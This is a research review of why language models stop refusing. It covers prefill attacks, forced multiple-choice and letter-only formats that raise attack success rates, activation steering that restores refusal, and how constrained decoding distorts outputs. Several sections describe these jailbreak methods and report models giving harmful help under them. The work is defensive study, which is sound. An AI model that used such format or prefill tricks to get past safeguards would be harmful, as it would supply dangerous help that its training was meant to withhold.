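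The probe reads activations at the end of the prompt, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, they reflect the decision to refuse. It might therefore be detecting an upcoming refusal instead of harm. The SmolLM2 results are evidence against this. Without a prefill, that model refused only 63% of the harmful requests, yet the average probe score across all of them was 0.958. Since the maximum score is 1, the requests it didn't refuse must have averaged at least about 0.89.

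A more serious concern is that the probe may be responding to wording rather than harm. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, the probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the unsafe requests an average score of 0.49 and the harmless ones 0.21. The unsafe requests correctly scored higher, but 0.49 is far below the scores on AdvBench, so some of what the probe detects must be AdvBench's style. Kwon argues that this effect cancels out when the refused and answered requests come from the same set. That would rule out style as the explanation for a gap between their scores, but Kwon found no gap, and a probe that detected only AdvBench's style would also have found none.

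A test with a weaker prefill gives better evidence. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests after this prefill and answered the other 29. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. The length of the request and its number of alarming words predicted almost nothing about refusal. So the harm score seems to be related to refusal when the prefill leaves the outcome open, and a stronger prefill seems to outweigh it. With only 70 requests, the evidence is moderate.

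### Restoring refusal from the inside

Kwon then changed the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B while it continued a prefilled reply. If adding the harm signal to the reply brings refusal back, the signal can influence what the model does.

Kwon first replaced the activations at the start of the reply with average activations from harmful prompts, and refusal returned to 100%. Average activations from harmless prompts had the same effect, so apparently any large disturbance interrupted the continuation, and the model then went back to refusing.

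A gentler change gave more convincing results. Adding only the harm direction, at one layer, restored refusal on 48% of 100 harmful requests. To measure the effect of disturbance alone, Kwon also tested 24 random directions of the same size. These restored refusal on 14% of requests on average, though a few did far better. When Kwon computed the harm direction from a separate set of requests, it restored 42%, compared with 13% for random directions. By this comparison, disturbance accounts for roughly 30% of the effect.

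In the next experiment, Kwon applied the direction at different positions in the reply. The window covered 22 tokens: the four-token prefill and the first 18 tokens the model generated. The "first half" of the reply is therefore only the prefill plus about seven generated tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusal |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| A single token at the onset | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
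| Whole window | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window, at half strength | 0% |

The last two rows control for the total amount added. Doubling the strength on the second half added as much in total as normal strength across the whole window, but it restored almost no refusals. Halving the strength across the whole window added as much as full strength on the first half, but it restored none. So both the position and the strength at each token matter. Changing the prefill was also essential, since refusal came back in at most 3% of cases when Kwon changed only the generated tokens.

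The result also depended on the wording of the prefill. The harm direction restored refusal in 86% of cases after a single word of agreement, but in only 6% to 12% after a longer opening that promised detailed instructions.

Kwon got a stronger effect by shifting the model's activations towards those of its own refusals. Kwon took the average activations during ordinary refusals, subtracted the average during prefilled replies, and added the difference to the activations in new prefilled replies. Kwon computed the difference on 260 requests and tested it on 100 others. Refusal rose from about zero to 74% when the change covered the first half of the reply, and to 78% when it covered the whole reply. Random changes of the same size restored no refusals. On harmless requests with the same prefill, refusal rose only from 12% to 18%, so the change did not make the model refuse everything. The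 result was similar for Phi-3-mini, at 69%.

The transplant is more effective than the harm direction, but it is less informative about harm. Its activations come from a model partway through writing a refusal, so they presumably carry information about the refusal's words. The result shows that a prefilled reply can still turn into a refusal early on, but not that the harm signal would normally cause this.

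### A control without safety training

The opening may affect the reply so strongly because a prefill disables some mechanism that safety training built. Alternatively, the model may just be continuing a text that has already begun, as any language model would.

To separate these explanations, Kwon blocked attention from the early generated tokens to the prefill, so those tokens could no longer draw on it directly. The block cannot affect the first generated token, because the model computes that token from the prefill's last token. The experiment therefore tests only what makes the model continue the reply once it has started.

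In the safety-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. To test whether losing attention in general caused this, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt, which left refusal at 1% and harmful instructions at 50%. Blocking only the later tokens had almost no effect. On harmless requests, the early block raised refusal from 0% to only 4%.

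The most informative control repeats the test on the pretrained version of the same model, which has had no safety training and doesn't refuse. Kwon therefore measured the rate of harmful content instead. Blocking attention to the prefill cut the rate from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. In the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 68% to 30% with the first block and to 66% with the second. These models have no safety mechanism for a prefill to switch off, yet they depend on the prefill in the same way as the safety-trained models. The simplest explanation is that both are continuing the text they were given.

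Safety training did affect where probability went when the block made the compliant continuation less likely. The safety-trained model moved 24% of the lost probability to words that open a refusal, compared with 3% in the pretrained model. This could be a suppressed safety mechanism recovering, or the model could be defaulting to refusal when its processing is disrupted. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Kwon also traced the prefill's influence through the early MLPs. The safety-trained and pretrained models again depended on the prefill to a similar degree, with no extra pull towards refusal.

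Given the control, most of the effect can be explained without assuming that the prefill specifically switches off safety, though the control doesn't rule that out. Blocking attention to the prefill restored refusal on only about a quarter of requests, so direct attention to the prefill is only part of the mechanism. In the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B, blocking attention removed the harmful content, but refusal stayed near 24%, the rate with the prefill and no blocking.

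### How this fits with shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues based their account of shallow alignment on token probabilities, not activations. Kwon's results agree with their main claim that the first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses. But changing a single token restored little refusal in Kwon's experiments, so the part of the opening that determines refusal is several tokens long.

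The activations also show that a model whose safety training is "shallow" can still represent a request as harmful, even if it has learned to act on this only at the start of a reply. That may be why extra training on replies that begin harmfully and then refuse works so well. Such training would only have to teach the model to act on that representation later in the reply.

### Results from other models

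Kwon's work has clear limits. It has a single author, its harmful requests come mainly from AdvBench, and the full set of experiments covers only two models, both from 2024 and with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Even adding the harm direction to both the prompt and the reply raised refusal of harmless requests to only 40%. Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, because the apparent separation came largely from harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

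The closest independent test also found that harm remained detectable after the refusal signal had almost gone, although the harm signal weakened too. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) measured how strongly activations point towards refusal words such as "sorry" and harm words such as "illegal", in standard deviations above the average for harmless text. Llama-3.1-8B was given 572 harmful requests with prefilled openings and gave harmful help on 383. On those 383, the refusal score fell from 1.57 at the start of the prefill to 0.72 at the end, and then averaged 0.23 in the text the model generated. The harm score fell from 1.55 to 1.30 and then averaged 1.15. Only the activations in the prompt are guaranteed to stay the same whatever the prefill.

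Other results conflict with Kwon's early window. In one version of their defence, Yang and colleagues strengthened the refusal signal only in the generated tokens, after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens. On one set of requests, this cut the attack success rate for Qwen3.5-4B from 91.7% to 4.8%, whereas Kwon had found almost no effect from changing generated tokens alone. The results probably differ because Kwon added one direction at one layer for a few tokens, while Yang and colleagues corrected several directions at many layers throughout the reply. It seems that a weak intervention has to fall within Kwon's window to work, while a stronger one can restore refusal later.

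Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, also restored refusal far into a reply by inserting, partway through a harmful answer, the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. After a harmful prefill of 100 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time. With the template tokens inserted, it refused over 95% of the time, even after a prefill of 500 tokens. In open models from several families, a probe on the inserted tokens separated harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, while probes on ordinary generated tokens did worse. When the tokens are inserted, the model has already processed a long harmful answer, so the probe may be detecting harm in the answer as well as in the request.

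In these newer experiments too, the disturbance itself can reduce harmful output. When Yang and colleagues replaced their refusal directions with random ones, the attack success rate on the small Gemma 4 model they tested fell from 82.7% to 0.3%. On three other models, random directions left the rate between 34.5% and 49.5%, while the refusal directions brought it below 4%. The direction matters in most of the models, but a fall in harmful output doesn't by itself show that an experiment has restored a model's recognition of harm.

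Kwon's findings and those of Arditi and colleagues can both be true, although they appear to conflict on how concentrated refusal is. Kwon disabled each of the 336 attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) in Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time, and refusal never fell. No single direction predicted well which requests the model would refuse after the weak prefill, while a probe using all the activations did better. If many components contribute to the same direction, removing any one of them changes little, but removing the direction from every layer cancels all their contributions at once.

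A prefill doesn't change the prompt, so the harm signal in the prompt survives, but it may not survive other attacks. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that reword the request and found that some suppressed the harm signal before the model had written anything. With one of these, the signal returned strongly once the model was writing the harmful reply, but it stayed weak with another that disguises requests as code. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) also reports a safety signal during generation, which the model's tendency to continue text coherently often overrides.

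In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) studied a larger recent model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. They found 13 cases in which the model refused a harmful statement but accepted a rewording, even though its output showed it understood that the two meant the same thing. Giving the reworded prompt the original's activations at one layer restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. They used no prefill, but they found the same gap Kwon describes, in which a model understands the meaning but does not refuse.

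## Why does asking for a single letter make refusal less likely?

An instruction to answer with one letter is part of the prompt, unlike a prefill, so it can change how the model processes the request. It also changes the task from responding to an open question, which the model can answer or decline, to choosing the option that fits best. The model can make that choice without deciding whether it should answer at all.

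### Competing objectives

Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls these competing objectives because some prompts make it impossible to satisfy all of them. If a user asks a harmful question and wants only a letter in reply, the model can't follow the instruction without answering the question. Training has discouraged both disobeying instructions and answering harmful questions, so the reply depends on which effect is stronger for that prompt.

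Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, so their results are dated. But they argued that the conflict comes from the goals of training rather than a lack of ability, and so expected it to persist in larger models.

They proposed mismatched generalisation as another cause of failed refusals. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may learn to handle a format without learning to refuse in it. Exam questions are common on the web, but the harmful prompts in safety training probably rarely come with lettered options.

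These explanations suggest different remedies. If obeying and refusing conflict, a model can refuse more only by obeying less. If the model just lacks training examples, adding some should be enough.

### The same harmful question in seven formats

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, measured how much the form of a question affects refusal. They wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and translated them into English. Each question had four options, all harmful, and no way to decline. They put the questions to 14 models in seven formats, starting with the open question alone and adding demands step by step. The table gives the attack success rate for five of the models on the Chinese questions.

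| Format | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0.3% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Options listed | 0.3% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 4.3% | 7.0% |
| Labelled as multiple choice | 1.0% | 7.0% | 18.0% | 11.0% | 22.3% |
| Request to choose | 1.3% | 21.7% | 33.0% | 56.0% | 16.0% |
| Request to choose and explain | 1.7% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 72.3% | 78.0% |
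| Procedure requested too | 1.0% | 11.3% | 23.7% | 49.0% | 6.0% |
| Better method requested too | 1.0% | 13.0% | 18.0% | 52.3% | 6.3% |

Listing the options had little effect by itself. Most of the rise came from instructing the model to choose and to explain its choice. Results were similar for the English questions, where DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 1.3% to 96.7%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 6% in every format and both languages. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

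When the prompt also asked for a concrete procedure, the rates often fell again. The drop averaged 21.4 percentage points in Chinese. In English it was usually smaller, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rate hardly changed. Perhaps a request for a procedure looks more like the requests in safety training and so triggers the learned refusal, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Reasoning before the answer gave little protection. Qwen3-8B's highest rate on the Chinese questions was 86.7% with its reasoning stage and 96.0% without it. In English, the highest rate was 99.7% with reasoning and 98.3% without it.

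### Why a bare letter did not count

Chen and colleagues counted a reply as harmful help only if it did more than give a letter, for example by justifying a harmful option or ranking it above the others. This rule is sensible because one letter out of four carries at most two bits of information and describes no method that the user hasn't already supplied.

But the rule makes neighbouring formats harder to compare. A model that answers only "B" scores zero when the prompt just asks it to choose, but when the prompt also asks for an explanation, the same model has to write text that the judges can count. Part of Llama-3.1-8B's jump from 16.0% to 78.0% may come from this change in what the judges could see.

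It is also unclear how consistently the judges applied the rule. Under the instructions for the study's human check, any selection of a harmful option counts. When the researchers told GPT-4o to give only its choice, its rate fell only from 31.0% to 30.0%. Either GPT-4o still wrote out the text of the option, or the judges counted some selections without that text.

A stricter measure, which largely avoids this problem, counts only replies with usable steps or other information that makes the harm substantially easier to carry out. The average rate by this measure rose from 4.7% for open questions to 53.4% in Chinese, and from 5.0% to 51.7% in English, when the prompt asked for a choice and an explanation. So the format changed what the replies contained as well as how readily the models named a letter.

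### Is the forced choice the cause?

Chen and colleagues removed the four options but kept the request to answer and explain, to test which part of the prompt mattered. GPT-4o's rate fell from 31.0% to 8.7%, still well above the 1.0% for the open question. In this model, the options therefore account for most of the effect, and the wording of the request accounts for some of it.

They also shuffled the options. When GPT-4o complied both times, it chose the same option in 66.7% of cases, compared with 25% by chance, so it was mostly responding to the options' content rather than their position.

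Another control kept the harmful questions but replaced the options with harmless ones. In the four models tested, the strict measure fell from 27–71% to 2% or less, although the models still usually chose an option. A model that picks a harmless option has nothing harmful to explain, so the drop is less informative than it looks. It does show that the models rarely added a harmful method of their own when the options included none.

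These controls do not fully establish the causal claim. The seven formats differ in how firmly they ask for a choice, how much text they request and how they word the request, and several of these change at once between formats. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their results as evidence about behaviour, not as isolating a single cause. A cleaner test would change one element at a time and try several wordings of each.

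The source of the questions mattered at least as much as the format. When asked for a choice and an explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 5.7% of the human-written questions. On 900 Chinese questions written by three other models, it answered 56.3%, 95.7% or 99.7%, depending on which model wrote them. On the set written by GPT-5, it answered 91.3% even when the prompt only listed the options. Some of the generated questions may be less clearly harmful, so answering them would be less of a failure. Even so, a low rate on human-written questions is weak evidence that a model will refuse other questions in the same format.

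In a small pilot, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones paired with normal answers. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 65.0% to zero, and the model still answered all 60 new harmless ones. This supports the idea that missing training examples cause much of the problem, at least in a small model and for one format. If obeying and refusing were in deep conflict, the model should have answered fewer harmless questions after training.

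### How a model settles on a letter

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* examines what happens inside a model, using questions that were not designed to bypass refusals. They come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each of its 3,668 questions has four options, one of them correct. The researchers made open-ended versions by removing the options and rewording the roughly 23% of questions that depended on them.

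Llama-3.1-8B was given each open-ended question ten times, and Qwen3-8B was given each one eight times. Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%. When the prompt listed the options and required a single letter, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused at least six times out of ten. Llama picked the correct letter about as often on those questions as on ones it had never refused, so it could identify answers that it usually declined to write out.

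The researchers used a tuned lens to track the answer as it formed. A tuned lens estimates, from a model's activations at a given layer, which token the model will output. The probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen3-8B.

Refusals of the open questions formed more slowly. Nearly all of Llama's refusals begin with the token "I", which rarely opens its other replies, so the researchers used its probability as a signal of refusal. That probability rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25. When a letter was required, the probability stayed near zero at every layer.

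The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The table gives approximate values for Llama at layer 11, where the difference was clearest.

| Prompts | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 0.34 |
| WMDP questions Llama mostly refused, open form | 0.11–0.12 |
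| The same questions, letter required | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.03 |

Requiring a letter moved the hazardous questions almost all the way to the harmless end. The open versions were already much closer to the harmless prompts than to the harmful ones, perhaps because they read like exam questions. Removing the refusal direction from the multiple-choice prompts left the letter probabilities almost unchanged, so the direction doesn't seem to carry information about which answer is right.

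The researchers propose that the model commits to a letter quickly, which prevents the slower build-up of a refusal. But the refusal signal is already weak at layer 11, and the commitment to a letter appears only at layers 15 to 18. A layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so the commitment can't have weakened the signal at layer 11, which rules out the simplest version of this idea. Something in the prompt must have weakened the signal before the letter emerged.

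### The instruction matters more than the options

A further experiment traced the drop in refusals to the instruction to reply with only a letter. It varied the text around 154 questions that Llama had mostly refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. With only the question and its options, the refusal token had a probability of about 0.5. A sentence describing the task as multiple choice left it between about 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the letter-only instruction cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75.

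Three wordings of the instruction gave similar results, and it made no difference whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. Qwen3-8B also committed to a letter only when the prompt contained the instruction, but that test covered just 40 questions, all of which the model had sometimes refused.

This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that listing options did little until they asked the model to choose one. Their test without options seems to suggest the opposite, because harmful help fell sharply, but the two studies measured different things. The WMDP experiment measured only the first token of the reply, which the instruction largely determines. Chen and colleagues looked for harmful content, and the options supplied much of it.

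Some of the fall from 0.5 to 0.05 occurs because a model that follows the instruction can't begin with "I", whatever it has computed about the danger of the question. The activations at layer 11 are therefore better evidence that the format affects more than the first word. But the WMDP experiments measured only the refusal direction and didn't track harmfulness, which models seem to represent separately, as an earlier section explained. Llama may still represent these questions as hazardous when it answers with a letter.

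### Removing the heads that choose the letter

If the letter and the refusal compete, lowering the letter's score should make refusal more likely. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tests this by disabling the ten attention heads in Llama that directly raised the scores of the four letters the most. The test used multiple-choice questions that had played no part in ranking the heads.

The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers changed almost nothing.

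The refusal token's probability was bound to rise somewhat, because probabilities add up to 1 and whatever the correct letter lost had to go to other tokens. If all other tokens had gained in proportion to their original probabilities, the refusal token would have reached only about 0.012. It reached 0.05, which suggests that the letter and refusal compete specifically with each other. This comparison is rough, because the disabled heads also supported the wrong letters.

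The effect was still small. The correct letter remained about 13 times as probable as the refusal token, so the model would nearly always have answered. The disabled heads are also in roughly layers 24 to 31, so they can explain how the letter ends up more probable than the refusal token, but not why the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11.

The causal result did not replicate in Qwen3-8B. Disabling its letter heads had much less effect on the answer, and the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero. The difference along the refusal direction was also weak. Qwen rarely refused these questions even in open form, so there was less refusal to restore. The evidence that competition with the letter suppresses refusal comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

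### When every option is wrong

The tendency to choose one of the options also appears with harmless questions. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. With no hint that the options might be wrong, Gemini 1.5 Pro said that neither answer was right or gave the correct sum 64.5% of the time. Llama 3.1-405B did so 42.5% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o could do the sums, and it always chose correctly when one of the options was right.

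Training models as assistants often made this worse. The pretrained Qwen2-Math-7B gave a good reply to 99% of the sums, while its assistant version did so for 16%. For DeepSeekMath-7B, the figure fell from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, then rose to 100% after further training on human preferences. So learning to follow instructions can weaken a model's tendency to object, and later training can restore it.

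Here too, removing the instruction to answer with a letter made a large difference, raising the share of good replies from 9% to 84% in one comparison. People also miss trick questions like these. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers a quiz that included three of them, with a text field for answers, and 14 volunteers caught none.

The two 2026 studies describe different parts of this work and cite it for opposite conclusions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* cites it as evidence that trained models pick an invalid option instead of abstaining, while Chen and colleagues cite it as a case in which models tend to refuse. Models chose wrong answers to the sums, but they mostly refused to answer a separate set of 50 questions on everyday safety, such as what to do about a suspected gas leak, where both options were dangerous or plainly wrong.

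| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer may not be listed | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| No hint | 88% | 80% | 96% |
| The model must choose one option | 68% | 60% | 82% |

The table shows the share of questions on which each model rejected both options. All three models did so less often as the instruction became firmer, which fits the competing-objectives account.

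These questions are a poor guide to how models handle harmful requests, though. A person asking about a gas leak wants safe advice, so rejecting two dangerous suggestions helps them. In Chen and colleagues' questions, the user wants something harmful and the options are plausible ways to get it, so being helpful conflicts with being safe. Góral and colleagues also tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

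### What a multiple-choice safety score measures

A multiple-choice score on hazardous questions measures what a model knows, not whether it would help. Suppose two models both choose the right letter on 70% of the WMDP questions, but one refuses nearly all the open-ended versions and the other answers them in detail. The second model is much more useful to someone planning an attack, even though the scores are the same.

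The test is still useful for measuring knowledge, and a format that suppresses refusal helps, because a refusal would otherwise look like ignorance. However, the score isn't evidence about safeguards. A low score can mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse to share the knowledge it has.

Answering a question is not always a safety failure. A single letter reveals little, and a model that names the right enzyme in an exam may be behaving reasonably. The concern is stronger when the model goes on to explain its answer, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, or when the letter triggers an action in a program, so a test has to match the use it is meant to predict.

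The format also affects scores on tests that don't involve harmful requests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table gives the pooled results for four of the five tests, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Not simply agreeing with the user's views | 33.7% | 53.3% |
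| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The models looked safer but less knowledgeable when they answered in their own words. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look less safe as well as safer. On general knowledge questions, a list of options lets the model recognise an answer it might not have produced unaided. On the questions about agreeing with the user, the list shows the model the flattering answer.

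Changing the format can reverse how two models rank. On the same questions about agreeing with the user, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%) but lower in open-ended form (60.0% to 75.0%).

Gringras describes these gaps as differences between whole testing procedures. They don't show that the models became safer or less safe, because the scoring method changed too. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judged the open answers, so a lenient judge could produce part of the gap. The judge accepting vague replies doesn't seem to explain why open answers scored well on social bias, since the gap was wider, at 8.2 points, on questions where the passage gave a definite answer.

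Software around a model can also change the format without the tester noticing. In a larger experiment with six models, Gringras tested a system that splits a task into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the results. The system lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. The copies had mostly received the questions without their answer options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of five models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, regained nothing. A tester who looked only at the final scores might have concluded that the system made the models less safe.

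### Forced choices in opinion surveys

Researchers who use forced choices to measure political opinions in language models face a similar problem. A common instrument is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that 10 of 12 earlier studies with this test used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

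When they left that demand out, all ten models often gave no valid answer. Even the most compliant one failed to choose on about a quarter of the propositions, and four never chose. In the 100 invalid replies that the researchers read, the model argued both sides in 63 and refused outright in 6. Forcing a choice therefore removed mainly balanced answers, which the test had no way to record, rather than refusals.

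Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and the small model Mistral 7B to write about each proposition, for example in a blog post, and take a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in its own text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. Random variation would have produced changes in both directions, so the format seems to have shifted the answers systematically.

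Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. Across ten paraphrases of the multiple-choice question, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. These models are from 2023, but later work has found similar problems.

The format may even create the political leanings that such tests measure. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave two versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 unfinished sentences, many on contested political issues. The pretrained version often completed them in a partisan voice, while the assistant version gave balanced answers to all of them. Tam argues that the left-leaning results of many earlier studies may come from forcing a choice, since a model that would normally present both sides has to pick one. This is plausible, but Tam used only open prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how the same model would answer if forced to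 choose.

Not every model becomes neutral when it can write freely. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models' open-ended writing on 107 issues in the Swedish election. With neutral prompts, GPT's replies were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, while Grok mostly supported the proposition on 50 and DeepSeek on 38. The propositions pointed in various political directions, so supporting them isn't the same as leaning left or right. No model refused most of the time on any issue, so open-ended questions did not simply produce evasion.

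For cultural values, researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. *GYROval* (2026) summarises the conflicting results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers look close to random after correction for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural patterns without fixed options, and Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers in both formats. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan and Casper questioned whether such surveys measure a stable property of the model and showed that results from a narrow choice of experiments can be misleading.

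Two forced-choice tests can also give different results. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire with four possible answers, and asked nine leading models to vote yes or no in 48 real referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most of the leading models agreed more with the centre in the referendums. The different answer scales explain part of the change in the amount of agreement, but Barmettler argues that they don't explain the shift towards the centre.

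A forced vote can also make caution look like a political position. With no way to abstain, a model that prefers to leave things as they are votes against nearly every proposal. Grok 4.20 voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large in 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no usable vote in 98% of cases in the main version of the test, although the prompt allowed only yes or no. Barmettler counted ambiguous and multi-paragraph answers as refusals, so in some of these replies Gemini may have discussed the proposal instead of declining. Either way, asking Gemini for one word did not have the effect that asking Llama for one letter had.

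## What happens to refusal when only schema-valid text is allowed?

A model can disobey an instruction to answer in one word, as Gemini did with the Swiss referendums. Constrained decoding prevents this, so the model can refuse only if the schema or the service allows a refusal.

### How the software blocks tokens

The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the structured output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all work this way. OpenAI uses context-free grammars, which can describe structures nested to any depth, such as menus within menus. When OpenAI launched the feature in 2024, converting a typical schema took under 10 seconds, and the service stored the result for later requests.

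The model then writes its reply, and the same steps repeat for every token:

1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software works out which tokens the grammar allows next, given the reply so far.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It samples one token and appends it to the reply.

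This procedure is called masking. If h is the prompt plus the reply so far, and p(v | h) is the model's probability for token v, masking replaces it with

q(v | h) = p(v | h) / α(h) if the grammar allows v, and 0 otherwise,

where α(h) is the total probability of the allowed tokens. If α is 0.02, the model had put 98% of its probability on tokens that the software then blocked, and each allowed token becomes 50 times as probable.

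The set of allowed tokens changes as the reply grows. OpenAI gives the example of a schema with one numeric field called "value". An opening brace is allowed at the start, but not once the model has written the brace and the first letters of "value".

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the rule as blocking all tokens that provably lead to invalid output. A token is therefore allowed if some valid text could follow it, even text the model would almost never write.

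### Why masking doesn't give the model's best valid answer

Suppose a reply can begin with opening A (probability 0.8) or opening B (probability 0.2). Without constraints, the model would produce valid text 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Valid text can follow either opening, so the software blocks neither, and the reply begins with A 80% of the time. After A, the software blocks every token that would make the reply invalid, so the model produces text it would rarely have written without the constraint.

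A developer could instead let the model write freely and discard every invalid reply. Among the replies that remain, the share that begins with A is

P(A | valid) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.008 / 0.188 ≈ 0.04.

Masking produces A about 19 times as often as this. With greedy decoding, it would always produce A, even though the valid replies that begin with B are together more than 22 times as probable as A.

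The gap arises because masking rescales the probabilities at each step without looking ahead, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as a local decision. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) works out the effect on a whole reply. If the model would write a valid reply y with probability p(y), masking produces it with probability

q(y) = p(y) / (α(h₁) × α(h₂) × … × α(hₙ)),

with one factor for each token. If all the blocked probability in the example falls at a single step, the divisor is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. This gives 0.008 / 0.01 = 0.8 and 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2, the same shares as before.

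The distortion can become large when the allowed tokens have little probability for many steps. In a small example in the same paper, their share of the probability stayed below 0.53 and was close to zero for the early tokens. The allowed tokens also have little probability at the start when a model would refuse in prose, because a model about to write "I'm sorry" gives very little probability to an opening brace.

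### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues gave this problem a formal treatment in 2024 under the name grammar-aligned decoding. The aim is to remove the invalid replies without changing how probable the valid ones are relative to each other. In the notation of *AdapTrack* (2025), any two valid replies s and s′ should satisfy

P(s | valid) / P(s′ | valid) = P(s) / P(s′).

To achieve this one token at a time, the software has to weight each token by the probability that the model would go on to complete a valid reply. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that Park and colleagues call this weight the expected future grammaticality. If c(h, v) is the weight for token v, the correct probability is

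P(v | h, valid) = p(v | h) × c(h, v) / Σ p(w | h) × c(h, w),

where w in the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the worked example, c is 0.01 for A and 0.90 for B. Ordinary masking amounts to setting c to 1 for every allowed token.

Masking can cause this distortion even when the model doesn't prefer a bad opening. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that writes strings of five binary digits, with every string equally probable. The grammar accepts all 16 strings that start with 1, but only 00000 from those that start with 0, so 00000 should make up 1/17 of the valid output. Masking produces it half the time, because the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 the mask allows only more 0s.

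Calculating c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is rarely practical. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from repeated samples. The estimates start too high, and the algorithm lowers them whenever a sample reveals more probability on invalid text. The results can take thousands of samples to begin converging, so later researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, accept some distortion in exchange for speed. *GrammarRL* trains the model with the mask in place and rewards it for the quality of the complete reply.

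### Where a refusal can go

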